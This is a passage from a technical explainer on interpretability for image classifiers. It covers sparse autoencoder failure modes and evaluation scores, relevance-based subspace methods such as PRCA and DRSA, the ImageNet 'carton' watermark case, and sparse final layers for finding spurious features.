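4. **Train.** Adjust the weights and constants to minimise, on average over many pictures,

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ·‖z‖₁.

The squared term is the reconstruction error. The L1 term ‖z‖₁ is the sum of the latents' absolute values, and λ sets its weight. A TopK autoencoder doesn't need this term, since k already limits the number of active latents. Many versions, including the one in *Local-Global Sparse Autoencoders for Multiscale Interpretability in Vision Models* (Benou and Riklin Raviv, 2026), add a term that discourages latents from becoming permanently inactive.

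The original network does not change during this training. In the wolf example, a wolf on snow has the activations x = (1.41, 0), so only one unit is active. Suppose an SAE has learned four directions for these two units: shape, snow, and two others we can call water and text. Let b be zero and the encoder use the same directions as the decoder.

| Latent | Direction | Score before c | Latent with L1 | Latent with TopK, k = 2 |
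|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shape | (0.71, 0.71) | 1 | 0.9 | 1 |
| Snow | (0.71, −0.71) | 1 | 0.9 | 1 |
| Water | (−0.71, −0.71) | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| Text | (−0.71, 0.71) | −1 | 0 | 0 |

The TopK version has c = 0 and reconstructs the activations exactly, up to rounding: 1·(0.71, 0.71) + 1·(0.71, −0.71) = (1.41, 0). Two active latents, each with its own meaning, now represent the one active unit.

The L1 version has λ = 0.2 and c = −0.1 for each latent. It reconstructs (1.27, 0), with an error of 0.02, a penalty of 0.2 × 1.8 = 0.36 and a loss of 0.38. An exact reconstruction would have a loss of 0.40, so the penalty makes every active latent slightly too small. (The directions have length 1. Without this rule, an SAE could avoid the penalty by combining tiny latents with very long directions.)

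### Splitting, absorption and composition

The loss rewards short codes, and the shortest code doesn't always match the way people divide up a picture. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (Klotz, Dantas et al., 2026) describes three ways this can go wrong.

**Feature splitting** spreads one concept over several latents. For example, one latent may represent stripes and another the belly, instead of a single latent representing "striped belly". Neither matches the concept well, though together they may describe it completely.

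In **feature absorption**, a general latent fails to activate on some relevant inputs because more specific latents cover them. Suppose an SAE has one latent for snow and another for ski slopes. The ski-slope latent's direction can include snow, so the snow latent can stay inactive on ski slopes, which reduces the sparsity penalty. Someone who used the snow latent to find where the classifier detects snow would then miss all the ski slopes.

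**Feature composition** merges concepts that occur together, which can lower the loss. In the example from the table above, suppose the SAE has a spare fifth latent with the direction (1, 0). It can then describe the wolf on snow with this latent alone, at a strength of 1.31, and the loss falls from 0.38 to 0.27. But (1, 0) is the unit u1, which mixes the concepts that the SAE was supposed to separate.

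Klotz and colleagues found a similar case in an SAE with 2,048 latents. The four pictures that most activated the best match for "sports ball" were all related to tennis, and one had no visible ball. In another case, latents matched to birds with orange upperparts also responded to birds with orange underparts, so they captured the colour but not its position. The attribute "purple underparts" is rare, and none of the top four pictures for its matching latent showed it.

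Whether a merged latent is a mistake also depends on what the latent is used for. Benou and Riklin Raviv give the example of "street", a concept made up of pedestrians, a crosswalk, a road and cars. A latent for the whole scene may be useful for describing a picture, but it is too coarse for diagnosing a classifier.

### Testing latents on edited pictures

Klotz and colleagues measured how often latents correspond to human concepts. They used two labelled collections of photographs: CUB, with 312 attributes of birds, and COCO, with 80 kinds of object in everyday scenes. They trained SAEs on the final-layer representations of CLIP and of DINOv2, an image encoder trained without labels. They compared dictionaries of 128 to 4,096 latents and four sparsity rules: TopK; BatchTopK, which keeps the highest scores across a batch of pictures; JumpReLU, which learns a threshold for each latent; and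 Matryoshka, which nests smaller dictionaries inside larger ones.

They counted a latent as present in a picture if its activation was above zero, and compared this with the human label using the F1 score,

F1 = 2·precision·recall / (precision + recall).

Precision is the share of the latent's pictures that have the label, and recall is the share of labelled pictures in which the latent is active. To allow for splitting, they also matched each label with up to three latents. A search picks the latent that fits best, sets aside the pictures it covers, and looks for another that fits the rest. If one latent covers six of ten striped birds and another covers the remaining four, with no false alarms, their F1 scores are 0.75 and 0.57 separately and 1 together. Groups of latents consistently matched labels better than single latents. Even so, all the SAEs did much worse than linear classifiers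 trained with labels on the same representations.

A good match may still rest on something that merely accompanies the concept, as with the tennis latent. Klotz and colleagues therefore had an image generator edit photographs so that one attribute changed and the rest stayed the same. After filtering, they had 2,933 pairs of bird pictures, for example with a plain and a spotted breast, and 2,534 pairs of scenes with and without an object. If the matched latents encode the attribute, they should become active when it appears and inactive when it disappears. Their TAPAScore subtracts the average change for removed attributes from the average change for added ones:

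TAPAScore = Δadd − Δrem.

For the scenes, from which the generator only removed objects, Δadd is 0.

As a check, they ran the same tests on an untrained SAE and on random activations. Matching scores clearly dropped, and the TAPAScore fell to almost zero. Some widely used scores failed this check. The monosemanticity score, which measures how similar a latent's most activating pictures are, hardly changed. Another score, which compares the neighbourhoods of pictures before and after encoding, was higher for the untrained SAE than for the trained ones.

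Larger dictionaries did not always help. With TopK on CLIP's bird representations, the matching score kept rising up to 2,048 latents, but the TAPAScore peaked early and then fell sharply. In a large dictionary, some latent will fit almost any label statistically, even if it doesn't respond when the attribute changes. On everyday scenes, three of the four CLIP variants also responded less selectively at the largest sizes, while the fourth, Matryoshka, improved up to 2,048 latents.

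The decline was milder with DINOv2, and on birds its Matryoshka SAE did best with the largest dictionaries, so the effect of dictionary size depends on the encoder and the sparsity rule. Klotz and colleagues recommend moderate sizes, but the best size may also depend on the amount of training data. They suspect that some of the larger SAEs overfitted the bird dataset, because reconstruction error on new pictures rose with size.

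The edits were also imperfect. In a blind recheck, reviewers rejected about 11 percent of the bird pairs that had passed the automatic filter. Latents matched to attributes that should have stayed the same switched on or off in 21 percent of cases for birds and 12 percent for scenes. Klotz and colleagues consider this low, but it is high for a diagnosis, since about one in five unchanged bird attributes would appear to have changed. Faulty edits may account for part of this.

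Like Network Dissection, the evaluation also gives no credit for concepts without a label, such as watermarks.

### Scores that do not agree

Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, wanted a measure of interpretability that needs no fixed list of labels. They adapted a test from language-model research, in which one model has to explain a latent well enough to predict its activations:

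1. Divide each picture into 16 squares and have a captioning model describe each square.
2. Give a language model the captions and the latent's activations for five strongly activating pictures, and ask it for the common concept.
3. Give a language model this concept and the captions for ten new pictures, five of them strongly activating and five random, and ask it to predict the activation in each square.
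4. Calculate the correlation between the predicted and the true activations.

The result is the autointerpretability score. To compare it with human judgment, the researchers gave participants the same task for two latents, one for tree branches and one for water, and used 16 participants' answers. The language model's scores had a correlation of 0.62 with the participants' scores across 14 pictures. With so few pictures, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from 0.13 to 0.87, and two latents with easily named concepts provide little evidence about harder ones. Shuffling the captions was a more reassuring control, as it lowered the average score for 100 latents from 0.35 to about zero.

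They then compared 27 SAEs, made from three image encoders, three collections and three sparsity rules. All the SAEs reconstructed the activations well, but the autointerpretability score did not correlate strongly with reconstruction quality, sparsity, the overlap between latent directions or the monosemanticity score. Most of the other scores did not correlate strongly with one another either. The exceptions were three correlations among the measures of sparsity and dictionary structure, two of which were in the opposite direction to what the researchers had expected.

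The disagreement with the monosemanticity score is especially awkward, since both scores are supposed to measure whether a latent has one clear meaning. For n pictures, the monosemanticity score is

MS = Σi Σl≠i ai·al·Sil / (n(n − 1)),

where ai is the latent's activation on picture i, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, and Sil is the similarity of pictures i and l according to another image encoder. On bird pictures, the original units of DINOv2's final layer scored 0.060 and the SAE's latents 0.050, so the SAE seemed to make things slightly worse. On the autointerpretability score, the units had 0.28 and the latents 0.35.

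The formula may explain much of this, because it divides by the number of all pairs of pictures, including pairs in which the latent is inactive. A latent that is fully active on ten nearly identical pictures out of 1,000, and inactive on the rest, scores only 90/999,000, or about 0.0001. A latent that is fully active on every picture scores their average similarity, which could easily be 0.3. In this form, the formula gives rare latents low scores even when they are pure. The published results fit this explanation. For every combination of encoder and collection, the score was highest for the SAEs with the most active latents and lowest for those with the fewest.

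Two of the three sparsity rules also produced SAEs that were hardly sparse. The SAEs had 12,288 latents for 384 or 768 units. About half of the latents were active under the L1 rule and about a fifth under TopK, so both had thousands of active latents. Only the third rule, which picks up to 100 latents one at a time, activated fewer latents than there were units. The study is good evidence that researchers can't substitute one of these scores for another, but weaker evidence about how interpretable a properly sparse vision SAE can be.

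The autointerpretability score relies on image captions, so it can miss features that captions leave out. A latent for JPEG compression would probably score badly, since captions are unlikely to mention compression. A latent with a low score may therefore still be useful for finding spurious features.

### Comparisons with random features

Large dictionaries contain some interpretable latents by chance, so a few convincing examples prove little. In *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models*, Olson, Hinck and colleagues (2025) compared latents for DINOv2 with ImageNet's tree of categories, in which several classes fall under "whale", for instance. For each latent, they found the smallest category that included all the classes that activated it, and calculated what share of the category's classes those were.

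Across all layers, 479 of 491,520 SAE latents covered more than 99 percent of their category, compared with 6 of the same number of random directions and none of the 61,440 original units. The SAEs found structure that random directions miss. Stronger evidence comes from one late layer, where 90 latents fully covered a category with several classes, such as whales, woodwind instruments or warships, since a latent that responds to a single class automatically has full coverage. The 479 latents are only about 0.1 percent of the total, and the measure does not reward responses to textures or backgrounds.

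In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested SAEs on language models against a harder baseline. They fixed part of each baseline SAE at random values, or let it move only slightly from them, and trained the rest. These restricted SAEs scored close to fully trained ones: 0.87 against 0.90 for interpretability, 0.69 against 0.72 for detecting concepts with a few latents, and 0.73 against 0.72 for making targeted edits. High scores on such tests therefore don't show that an SAE has learned the network's own features. The vision studies by Klotz, Olson and their colleagues used only untrained SAEs or random directions and activations as baselines, which are easier to beat.

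Korznikov and colleagues also tested SAEs on artificial activations, where they knew the true features. They placed 3,200 features in 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time, and gave the SAEs the correct number of latents. When some features were much more common than others, each of the four types of SAE explained about 71 percent of the variance. TopK recovered 43 percent of the true features and the other three types recovered only 7 to 9 percent, almost all of them the most frequent ones.

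This result doesn't depend on language, and it means that SAEs can easily miss rare spurious features. A watermark that appears in one picture out of 200 adds little to the average reconstruction error, so an SAE can leave it out with little increase in loss. The loss also doesn't include the class score, so a faint feature that decides the classification may get no latent, while a strong texture that doesn't affect the classification gets several. Methods that choose subspaces by their relevance to the prediction are meant to avoid this problem.

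### Stability across training runs

The random seed has a large effect on SAEs, as it did in the comparison of 12,000 models. Researchers usually measure this effect by training two SAEs on the same activations with different seeds, matching each direction in the first dictionary to the most similar direction in the second, and averaging the cosine similarities. *Aligned Training* (2026) attributes part of the difference between runs to the freedom to rescale latents, and part to the separate weights of the encoder and decoder.

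Most of the measurements come from language models. *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that about 64 percent of latents recurred across seeds at k = 64, about 56 percent at k = 128, and almost none at k = 256. A higher k may also make latents less dependable within a single SAE. In *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*, Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) found that raising k from 32 to 128 improved reconstruction, but the chance that a rare latent stayed active after a paraphrase fell from 65 to 50 percent.

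Archetypal SAEs, a remedy proposed in work on vision models, build each direction as a weighted average of representative activations. They were reported to produce much more stable dictionaries, but Brzozowski and Chung found that the runs in this comparison had all started from the same dictionary, so their agreement at the end was little evidence of stability. Brzozowski and Chung repeated the test on a language model with different random starting points. The average distance between two ordinary TopK dictionaries fell to about 0.17, while the archetypal ones were still about 0.35 apart.

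They also found a measurement fault that does affect vision models. Activations often have a mean far from zero, and directions built from them all share this mean, which makes the directions look alike. In DINOv2, the average cosine similarity between the representative activations was 0.30, and it fell to about zero once the mean was subtracted. Anyone who compares SAEs for an image classifier should therefore subtract the mean activation first.

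Stability is still a useful check. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026), another study of language models, found that a large group of latents recurred across seeds in a trained network, but the group collapsed when the network had random weights. Some latents had plausible explanations but did not recur. It is therefore worth training several SAEs to check that a latent recurs before relying on it in a diagnosis, even if its label is convincing.

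But a latent that recurs in every run can still mix a core feature with a spurious one. If nearly all the wolves in a collection stand on snow, encoding wolf and snow together lowers the loss whatever the seed, so every run may produce the same "wolf on snow" latent.

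## Measuring which features a prediction uses

A classifier may not use a latent even if that latent encodes only snow and recurs in every training run. In the wolf example, a score equal to 1.4 times shape ignores snow, even though we can still calculate the amount of snow from the two units. A diagnosis therefore needs two measurements for each feature: its activation, which shows how strongly it is present in a picture, and its relevance, which is the share of the class score that comes from it.

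### Present but unused

*Encoding, Decodability, and Use* (2026) defines a classifier as using a property M if interventions that set M to different values change the distribution of its outputs. The paper proves that a readout can recover M from a representation even when the classifier doesn't use M, because the prediction may depend only on some other property that stays the same when M changes. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026) gives a parallel from human vision, where researchers can decode an object's category from broad parts of the visual system, but only some of those parts predict how people categorise the object.

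Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, measured both properties in a vision transformer. Vision transformers cut a picture into square patches and keep a list of activations, called a token, for each patch. An additional token, CLS, collects information for the final answer. Huang and Chang trained the network to count up to ten black squares and rectangles until it made no mistakes on training or test pictures. At each layer, they then fitted a linear classifier to predict the count from a single token. They also replaced tokens with the corresponding ones from a picture with a different count to see whether the answer changed.

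In the final layers, readouts recovered the count from an object's token with more than 90 percent accuracy, but replacing that token had no effect on the answer. In the middle layers, the readouts were less accurate, yet replacing an object's token could change the answer from 1 to 2. Readouts could also recover the count from the CLS token from the middle layers onwards, but replacing it affected the answer only in the final layers. The architecture partly explains these results. A standard vision transformer computes its answer from the CLS token alone, so the object tokens after the last layer cannot affect it. In this test of one network on artificial pictures, readout accuracy was a misleading guide to where the network used the count.

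### Attribution

Attribution methods divide a class score among the pixels or units that produced it. Four are in common use.

- **Gradient × Input** multiplies each unit's activation by the derivative of the score with respect to that unit.
- **Integrated Gradients** uses the average derivative along a path, usually a straight line from zero to the actual activations.
- **The Shapley value** is the average change in the score when one adds the unit, taken over all possible orders of adding units. Since there are far too many orders, researchers use a random sample.
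- **Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP)** passes the score backwards through the network. Each unit k divides its relevance Rk among the units that feed it, in proportion to their contributions:

Rj = Σk [hj·wjk / Σi hi·wik]·Rk,

where hj is the activation of unit j in the layer below and wjk is its weight in unit k. If the network has no added constants, the relevances in every layer sum to the class score. This property is called conservation.

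Attributing a prediction to pixels produces a heatmap, which shows where the evidence is but not what it consists of. If snow has settled on the wolf's back, those pixels could be relevant because of the animal's outline or because of the snow. Delzer and Bender mention background texture and colour cast as another pair of features that overlap in this way. Deeper layers can help because they may represent such features separately.

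### Relevance along a subspace

Chormai, Herrmann and colleagues (2022), in *Disentangled Explanations of Neural Network Predictions by Finding Relevant Subspaces*, therefore attribute the score to directions inside the network. Let a be the vector of all activations at one layer. (The two wolf factors are simply "shape" and "snow" from here on.) Let c be the model's response, which shows how strongly the score depends on each unit. With LRP, a unit's response is its relevance divided by its activation, or 0 if the unit is inactive. With Gradient × Input, it is the derivative. Finally, let the columns of U be perpendicular directions of length 1, which together span a subspace. The relevance of this subspace is

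R = (Uᵀa)ᵀ(Uᵀc).

Uᵀa measures how far the activations extend along each direction, and Uᵀc measures how strongly the score responds to that direction. The formula multiplies the two and adds up the products, so a direction has no relevance if either is zero.

A wolf in a snowstorm could have shape at 1 and snow at 2, twice the maximum in the earlier examples. The units are then u1 = 3/√2 ≈ 2.12 and u2 = −1/√2 ≈ −0.71, and the response is c = (0.990, −0.141).

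| Part | Activation | Response | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit u1 | 2.12 | 0.99 | 2.1 |
| Unit u2 | −0.71 | −0.14 | 0.1 |
| Shape direction | 1 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Snow direction | 2 | 0.8 | 1.6 |

Both pairs sum to the class score of 2.2. Among the units, u1 accounts for 95 percent of the score, but it responds to both wolves and snow, so this figure is little help in identifying what the classifier uses. Among the separated directions, snow accounts for 73 percent. If the score were 1.4 times shape instead, the snow direction would still have an activation of 2, but its response and relevance would be 0.

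The two sums agree because relevance is conserved under any rotation. If the subspaces U1, …, UK are perpendicular and together fill the layer, then Σk UkUkᵀ is the identity matrix, and

Σk Rk = aᵀ(Σk UkUkᵀ)c = aᵀc.

Conservation therefore can't tell a good choice of subspaces from a bad one.

Once the subspaces are fixed, a second round of attribution traces each one's relevance back to the pixels, producing one heatmap per subspace. With LRP, these heatmaps add up to the ordinary LRP heatmap under reasonable assumptions. In an example for the class "basketball", four subspaces separated the court, the players' outfits, their faces and the ball. The classifier does not change, because the method only rotates the activations and rotates them back.

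### Finding the most relevant subspace

Chormai and colleagues propose two ways to choose U. Principal relevant component analysis (PRCA) looks for the d directions that together have the highest average relevance:

maximise E[(Uᵀa)ᵀ(Uᵀc)] subject to UᵀU = I.

E is the average over activations from pictures of one class, and the constraint keeps the directions perpendicular and of length 1. The problem has an exact solution. The columns of U are the eigenvectors of the matrix

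Σ = E[acᵀ + caᵀ]

with the d largest eigenvalues. (An eigenvector is a direction that the matrix only rescales, and the eigenvalue is the scaling factor. Here, each eigenvalue is twice the average relevance along its direction.) Replacing c with a turns PRCA into principal component analysis without subtraction of the mean, which looks only at the activations.

PRCA concentrates relevance but does not separate features. For the wolf in the snowstorm, the first PRCA direction is 0.53 times the shape direction plus 0.85 times the snow direction. This mixture has a relevance of 2.22, slightly more than the whole score, and the remaining direction has −0.02. PRCA can show which part of a layer matters for a class, but not how many features that part contains.

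Relevance and activation can differ greatly in real networks. In VGG16, the PRCA subspace had an average total relevance of 13.63 across 50 ImageNet classes, compared with 1.81 for the principal component subspace and 11.47 for the whole layer. In a newer network, NFNet-F0, the principal component subspace had a relevance of −2.22, so on average the strongest pattern in the activations counted against the correct class.

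Negative relevance matters for predictions too. Chormai, Hashemi and colleagues (2026), in *Distilling Lightweight Domain Experts from Large ML Models by Identifying Relevant Subspaces*, kept only the leading PRCA directions in one layer of a classifier and tested it on breeds of domestic cat. Two classes kept a reasonable accuracy, while the others fell to nearly zero. Accuracy reached its original level only after the researchers added directions with negative eigenvalues. They then changed the objective to

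E[(Uᵀa)ᵀ(Uᵀc)] + (1/β)·E[‖Uᵀa‖²] + β·E[‖Uᵀc‖²],

which also rewards directions with large activations or large responses, whatever their sign. With this version, about 100 directions were enough. (They also subtracted the mean activation and explained the lead of the top class over the runner-up, not a single class score.)

The researchers in that study wanted to train small networks to imitate a large one on a few classes, and choosing directions by relevance did not always help. When they used principal component analysis instead, the small network's accuracy fell from 96.8 to 96.5 percent on wading birds but rose from 73.1 to 75.1 percent on cats. Relevance may matter less for imitation than for diagnosis, since a small network can learn to ignore surplus information.

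### Separating several relevant subspaces

Disentangled relevant subspace analysis (DRSA) extends the idea to several subspaces. It divides the whole layer into K perpendicular subspaces, U = (U1 | … | UK), and considers only positive relevance. For subspace k and activation vector n, let

R⁺kn = max(0, (Ukᵀan)ᵀ(Ukᵀcn)).

The method then summarises each subspace over all N vectors and combines the K summaries:

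Sk = √[(1/N) Σn (R⁺kn)²],

maximise [(1/K) Σk √Sk]² subject to UᵀU = I.

Squaring the relevance gives most weight to the vectors for which a subspace matters most, so each subspace tends to specialise in certain pictures or parts of pictures. Taking the square root of Sk favours balanced values across the subspaces. Two subspaces with S values of 4 and 0 score 1, while two with values of 2 and 2 score 2.

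The objective has no exact solution, so Chormai and colleagues start from a random rotation, improve it in small steps and make the directions perpendicular again after each step. They use 500 training pictures per class and take the activations at 20 random positions in each picture, which gives 10,000 vectors per class. They do three runs and keep the one with the highest objective. This took about ten minutes for a layer with 512 channels.

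In the wolf example, if the collection contains one wolf on grass and one empty snowfield, the best pair of directions lies only about 6 degrees from the true shape and snow directions. But DRSA normally uses pictures of a single class. Suppose every picture shows a wolf on snow, with shape and snow both at strength 1, and the score is 1.4 times the shape strength, so the classifier ignores snow. The objective is then highest when both directions have a relevance of 0.7. One of them is 0.92 times the snow direction plus 0.38 times the shape direction. Because this direction is mostly snow, an analyst could easily conclude that snow supplies half the score.

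Sampling different positions reduces this risk, because a vector from the wolf's head may contain little snow and one from the background may contain no wolf. It does not help with features that occupy the same positions, such as a colour cast over the whole picture.

DRSA can also miss a spurious feature because it discards negative relevance. If grass lowers the wolf score, the classifier is partly using the background, but a subspace that captures grass does not increase DRSA's objective.

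### The patch-removal benchmark

Chormai and colleagues tested whether the subspaces capture what a classifier uses by dividing each picture into patches of 16 × 16 pixels and removing them, starting with the most relevant. They filled each gap from its surroundings. If the heatmap is accurate, the class score should drop quickly, so a smaller area under the curve of class score against patches removed is better. When testing several subspaces, they removed the most relevant patches of every subspace in parallel.

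The following table gives the results for the standard VGG16 with LRP, averaged over 50 ImageNet classes. A dash means the comparison did not include the method.

| Choice of subspace | One direction | Four subspaces |
|---|---|---|
| Whole layer, undivided | 5.97 | 5.97 |
| Random | 9.28 | 4.07 |
| Most relevant channel | 7.67 | – |
| Network Dissection labels | – | 3.36 |
| Activations only | 7.92 | 3.20 |
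| Relevance (PRCA or DRSA) | 5.36 | 2.81 |

A single PRCA direction out of 512 gave a better heatmap than the whole layer, probably because it left out evidence against the class. But across six combinations of network, dataset and attribution method, PRCA beat the whole layer in only two, though it always beat the other ways of choosing a direction.

DRSA had the best score in five of the six combinations and tied with the activations-only version in NFNet-F0. Dividing the VGG16 layer into random subspaces lowered the area from 5.97 to 4.07, about 60 percent of the total improvement, so much of the gain comes simply from having several heatmaps.

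The benchmark also favours features that appear in different parts of the image. Four subspaces score well if their heatmaps highlight different patches that all matter to the classifier. A subspace for snow and another for the outline of a snow-covered wolf would highlight many of the same patches. Separating them would add little to the score, even though an ordinary heatmap is least useful when features overlap.

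### The watermark in the "carton" class

Chormai and colleagues also used DRSA on a flaw that others had already found. *Finding and Removing Clever Hans* (2019) had reported that some ImageNet classes contain pictures with watermarks in Chinese characters, and that the standard VGG16 uses them to recognise cartons. The discovery came from SpRAy, a method that clusters heatmaps. In the "carton" pictures, the watermark usually runs across the centre. Many also have a web address or time stamp in the bottom right corner, but the usual cropping before classification removes it.

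The researchers divided a middle layer of VGG16 into four subspaces for "carton" and looked at heatmaps for a few representative pictures. The fourth subspace clearly highlighted the watermark. To check this, they labelled another 100 training pictures by hand and found the watermark in 42. Ranking these pictures by the relevance of the fourth subspace separated those with the watermark from those without it, with an AUROC of 0.909. For comparison, they grouped ordinary heatmaps into four clusters, and the most informative cluster reached 0.842.

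Both methods found the watermark, but the test was too small to establish which is better. With 100 pictures, the two values have approximate standard errors of 0.03 and 0.04, so the difference of 0.067 could be due to chance. The clustering also used a simpler algorithm than the original SpRAy. Chormai and colleagues expect DRSA to have a larger advantage when a spurious feature appears at varying positions, which is plausible because clustering compares heatmaps position by position.

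They next tried to correct the classifier by subtracting the relevance of the watermark subspace from the "carton" score. This subspace turned out to contain some other evidence as well, much of it negative, so they subtracted only the excess over the average for "carton" training pictures:

corrected score = score − max(0, R4 − E[R4]).

The test used the class "carton" and four classes that VGG16 tends to confuse with it: "crate", "envelope", "packet" and "safe". The researchers stamped a semi-transparent watermark on 25 percent of the pictures from those four classes. Accuracy fell from about 82 to 76 percent, which confirms that the watermark influences the predictions. The correction raised accuracy by 3.6 percentage points, mostly because the model labelled fewer of the other objects "carton". It did not lower accuracy on clean pictures, and the improvement was larger when half of the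 pictures from the four classes had watermarks.

They compared this with retraining only the last layer on pictures with added watermarks, a method from *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (2022), which raised accuracy by 4.8 points. ImageNet has 50 validation pictures per class, so the gains were 9 pictures out of 250 for the first repair and 12 for retraining, which is weak evidence of which repair is better.

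DRSA has the practical advantage that nobody has to produce watermarked pictures or decide how many to use. Chormai and colleagues call their approach purely unsupervised, which is true of how it calculates the subspaces, but a person still had to recognise the watermark in the heatmaps and decide that it was spurious.

Both repairs also depend on what the network has already learned. In *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023) note that last-layer retraining assumes the network has learned the core features well enough. They found that the retrained models remained susceptible to spurious correlations. Subtracting relevance makes a similar assumption, because it can remove the watermark's contribution but can't teach the network what cartons look like.

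### The attribution rule

Methods agree on the wolf classifier because its score is a weighted sum, but they may disagree on a deep network. For example, if a later unit outputs the larger of two values, shape at 1 and snow at 0.9, Gradient × Input gives shape all the relevance and snow none. The Shapley value gives shape 0.55 and snow 0.45, because snow contributes 0.9 when added first and nothing when added after shape. Removing snow leaves the score at 1, and removing shape lowers it only to 0.9. A feature's relevance is its share of the score, which may differ from how much the score changes when the feature is removed.

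LRP comes in several versions. One multiplies positive contributions by 1 + γ before dividing the relevance. If snow contributes 3 to a unit and grass contributes −1, the basic rule gives relevances of 3 and −1. With γ = 1, they become 2.4 and −0.4. The total is 2 in both cases, but the evidence against the class looks weaker with γ = 1.

The choice of rule can moderately change results on photographs. *Relevance Propagation as Entropic Optimal Transport on Filippov Neural Networks* (2026) compared two propagation rules on 200 pet photographs, using VGG16. The animal's head covered about 21 percent of the picture but had 51 percent of the pixel relevance under one rule and 46 percent under the other. The head is important under both rules, but a 50 percent limit for suspicious regions would flag it only under the first.

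Chormai and colleagues chose their attribution methods with the patch-removal test, where lower scores are better. On VGG16, Shapley values scored 4.91, LRP 5.78, Integrated Gradients 6.18 and Gradient × Input 7.08. On NFNet-F0, LRP did best, scoring 3.54 with γ = 0.01 and 3.64 with γ = 0.1. The researchers used 0.1 because its heatmaps looked less noisy. The difference in score is small, but a cleaner heatmap is not necessarily more faithful to what the network does, even if it is easier to read.

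Someone can also deliberately give a picture almost any heatmap by changing its pixels imperceptibly, while the output stays nearly the same. Chormai and colleagues did this to 50 pictures of Tibetan terriers. When they kept only the first PRCA direction, the manipulated heatmaps were closer to the originals than to the false targets. With more directions, the heatmaps came to resemble the targets. The first direction may therefore be a useful check on a suspicious heatmap, although the experiment covered only one class and one layer.

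### The layer and the number of subspaces

The layer determines which features the analysis can find. In Huang and Chang's counting network, for example, an analysis of the object tokens would show that the count is used in the middle layers but not at the end. Chormai and colleagues tested DRSA at three depths of VGG16, and it generally scored better than the version based on activations alone. This supports using relevance, but it doesn't show which layer would best reveal an unknown spurious feature.

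DRSA again did better in most cases when the number of subspaces was varied from 2 to 16. The right number for a diagnosis depends on how many features the class score uses, which nobody knows in advance. Four equal subspaces in a layer of 512 channels have 128 dimensions each. That is enough room for several features, which may be why the watermark subspace also contained other evidence. With too many subspaces, the reward for balance favors splitting one important feature into several parts.

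Using more subspaces helped to compare related classes. For six kinds of butterfly, the researchers divided a layer of NFNet-F0 into eight subspaces. They linked a subspace to a species if the 75th percentile of its relevance for that species exceeded the 85th percentile of its relevance for all six, which produced ten links. One subspace responded to the white dots that both monarchs and admirals have, and another to the orange and black pattern that only monarchs have.

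DRSA, like sparse autoencoders, has trouble with rare features. The carton watermark was common enough to influence the objective strongly, but if a watermark appeared in one picture out of 200, a random sample of 500 training pictures would include only two or three examples of it.

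## Finding spurious features across a classifier's classes

Chormai and colleagues used DRSA on a single class, "carton", where others had already found a watermark. With ImageNet's 1,000 classes, the last layer of a ResNet-50 has about two million weights, too many for people to inspect pictures for each one. A search across all classes therefore has to start by selecting the few features that contribute most to each class. People then look at the pictures that activate each feature and label it as core or spurious. Three studies from 2021 and 2022 established this procedure. They selected features in different ways, and each way misses some.

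### Refitting a sparse final layer

Wong, Santurkar and Mądry (2021), in *Leveraging Sparse Linear Layers for Debuggable Deep Networks*, kept the units of a trained network and refitted only its last layer, with a penalty that sets most weights to zero. In the simplest case, where the target is a number, the refit minimises

(1/2N)·‖Xβ + β0 − y‖² + λ·[(1 − r)/2·‖β‖² + r·‖β‖₁].

X contains the activations for N pictures, y the targets, β the weights and β0 a constant. The L1 term sets some weights to zero, as it does with latents in a sparse autoencoder, and the squared term keeps the fit stable when units are correlated. r sets the balance between the two terms. Raising λ step by step produces a series of classifiers, from one that uses every unit to one that uses none. Wong and colleagues chose the sparsest one whose accuracy stayed within 5 percent of the best. On ImageNet, 20 to 30 units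 per class were enough.

The table below gives the percent accuracy of a standard ResNet-50 with all units, with only the ten largest weights per class, and with only the remaining weights.

| Final layer | All units | Ten largest weights | All other weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 74.0 | 58.5 | 55.2 |
| Sparse | 72.2 | 69.8 | 10.8 |

In the original layer, the units outside the top ten still reach 55 percent on their own, so inspecting only the ten largest weights misses much of what the classifier does. The sparse layer relies almost entirely on its top ten units.

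Wong and colleagues also checked whether people understand the sparse layer better than the original. Crowd workers saw synthetic pictures of five units with their weights, but not the name of the class, and had to pick which of three photographs scored highest for that class. They were right 63 percent of the time with the sparse layer and 36 percent with the original, compared with 33 percent for random guessing.

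To find spurious features, the researchers drew 1,000 pairs of classes that share a heavily weighted unit. Workers saw the three pictures from each class that activate the unit most. They said whether all six shared a pattern, described it, and decided for each class whether it belonged to the object or its surroundings. Using two classes helps because pictures of a single class have many things in common, most of them unrelated to the unit. Five workers did each task and were paid seven US cents each, so testing both versions of the layer cost about $700. Workers recognised a common pattern in 20 percent more cases with the sparse layer.

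Two of the patterns marked as spurious were a chain-link fence for "ballplayer" and water for "snorkel". When the researchers pasted these patterns into pictures of other classes, the refitted sparse classifier changed its answer to "ballplayer" or "snorkel". The original classifier did so only in some cases. The main weakness of the approach is that the refitted classifier can behave differently from the original. Workers also judged a smaller share of the patterns spurious with the sparse layer than with the original, so refitting may drop some of the spurious features that the original relies on.

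### Labelling the top units of a robust network

Singla and Feizi (2021), in *Salient ImageNet*, left the last layer as it was and ranked the units by their average contribution to a class:

importance of unit j for class i = (mean activation of j on pictures the network assigns to i) × wij,

where wij is the weight of unit j in the score of class i. An earlier method had ranked units by how well they predict the network's errors. Singla and Feizi rejected this because a classifier that recognises every wolf by the snow makes no errors on such pictures, so the snow unit would rank low.

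The units came from a ResNet-50 made robust by training on pictures with small pixel changes designed to mislead it. Changing a picture to increase the activation of one of its units usually produces recognisable objects or textures, whereas doing this with an ordinary network tends to produce noise.

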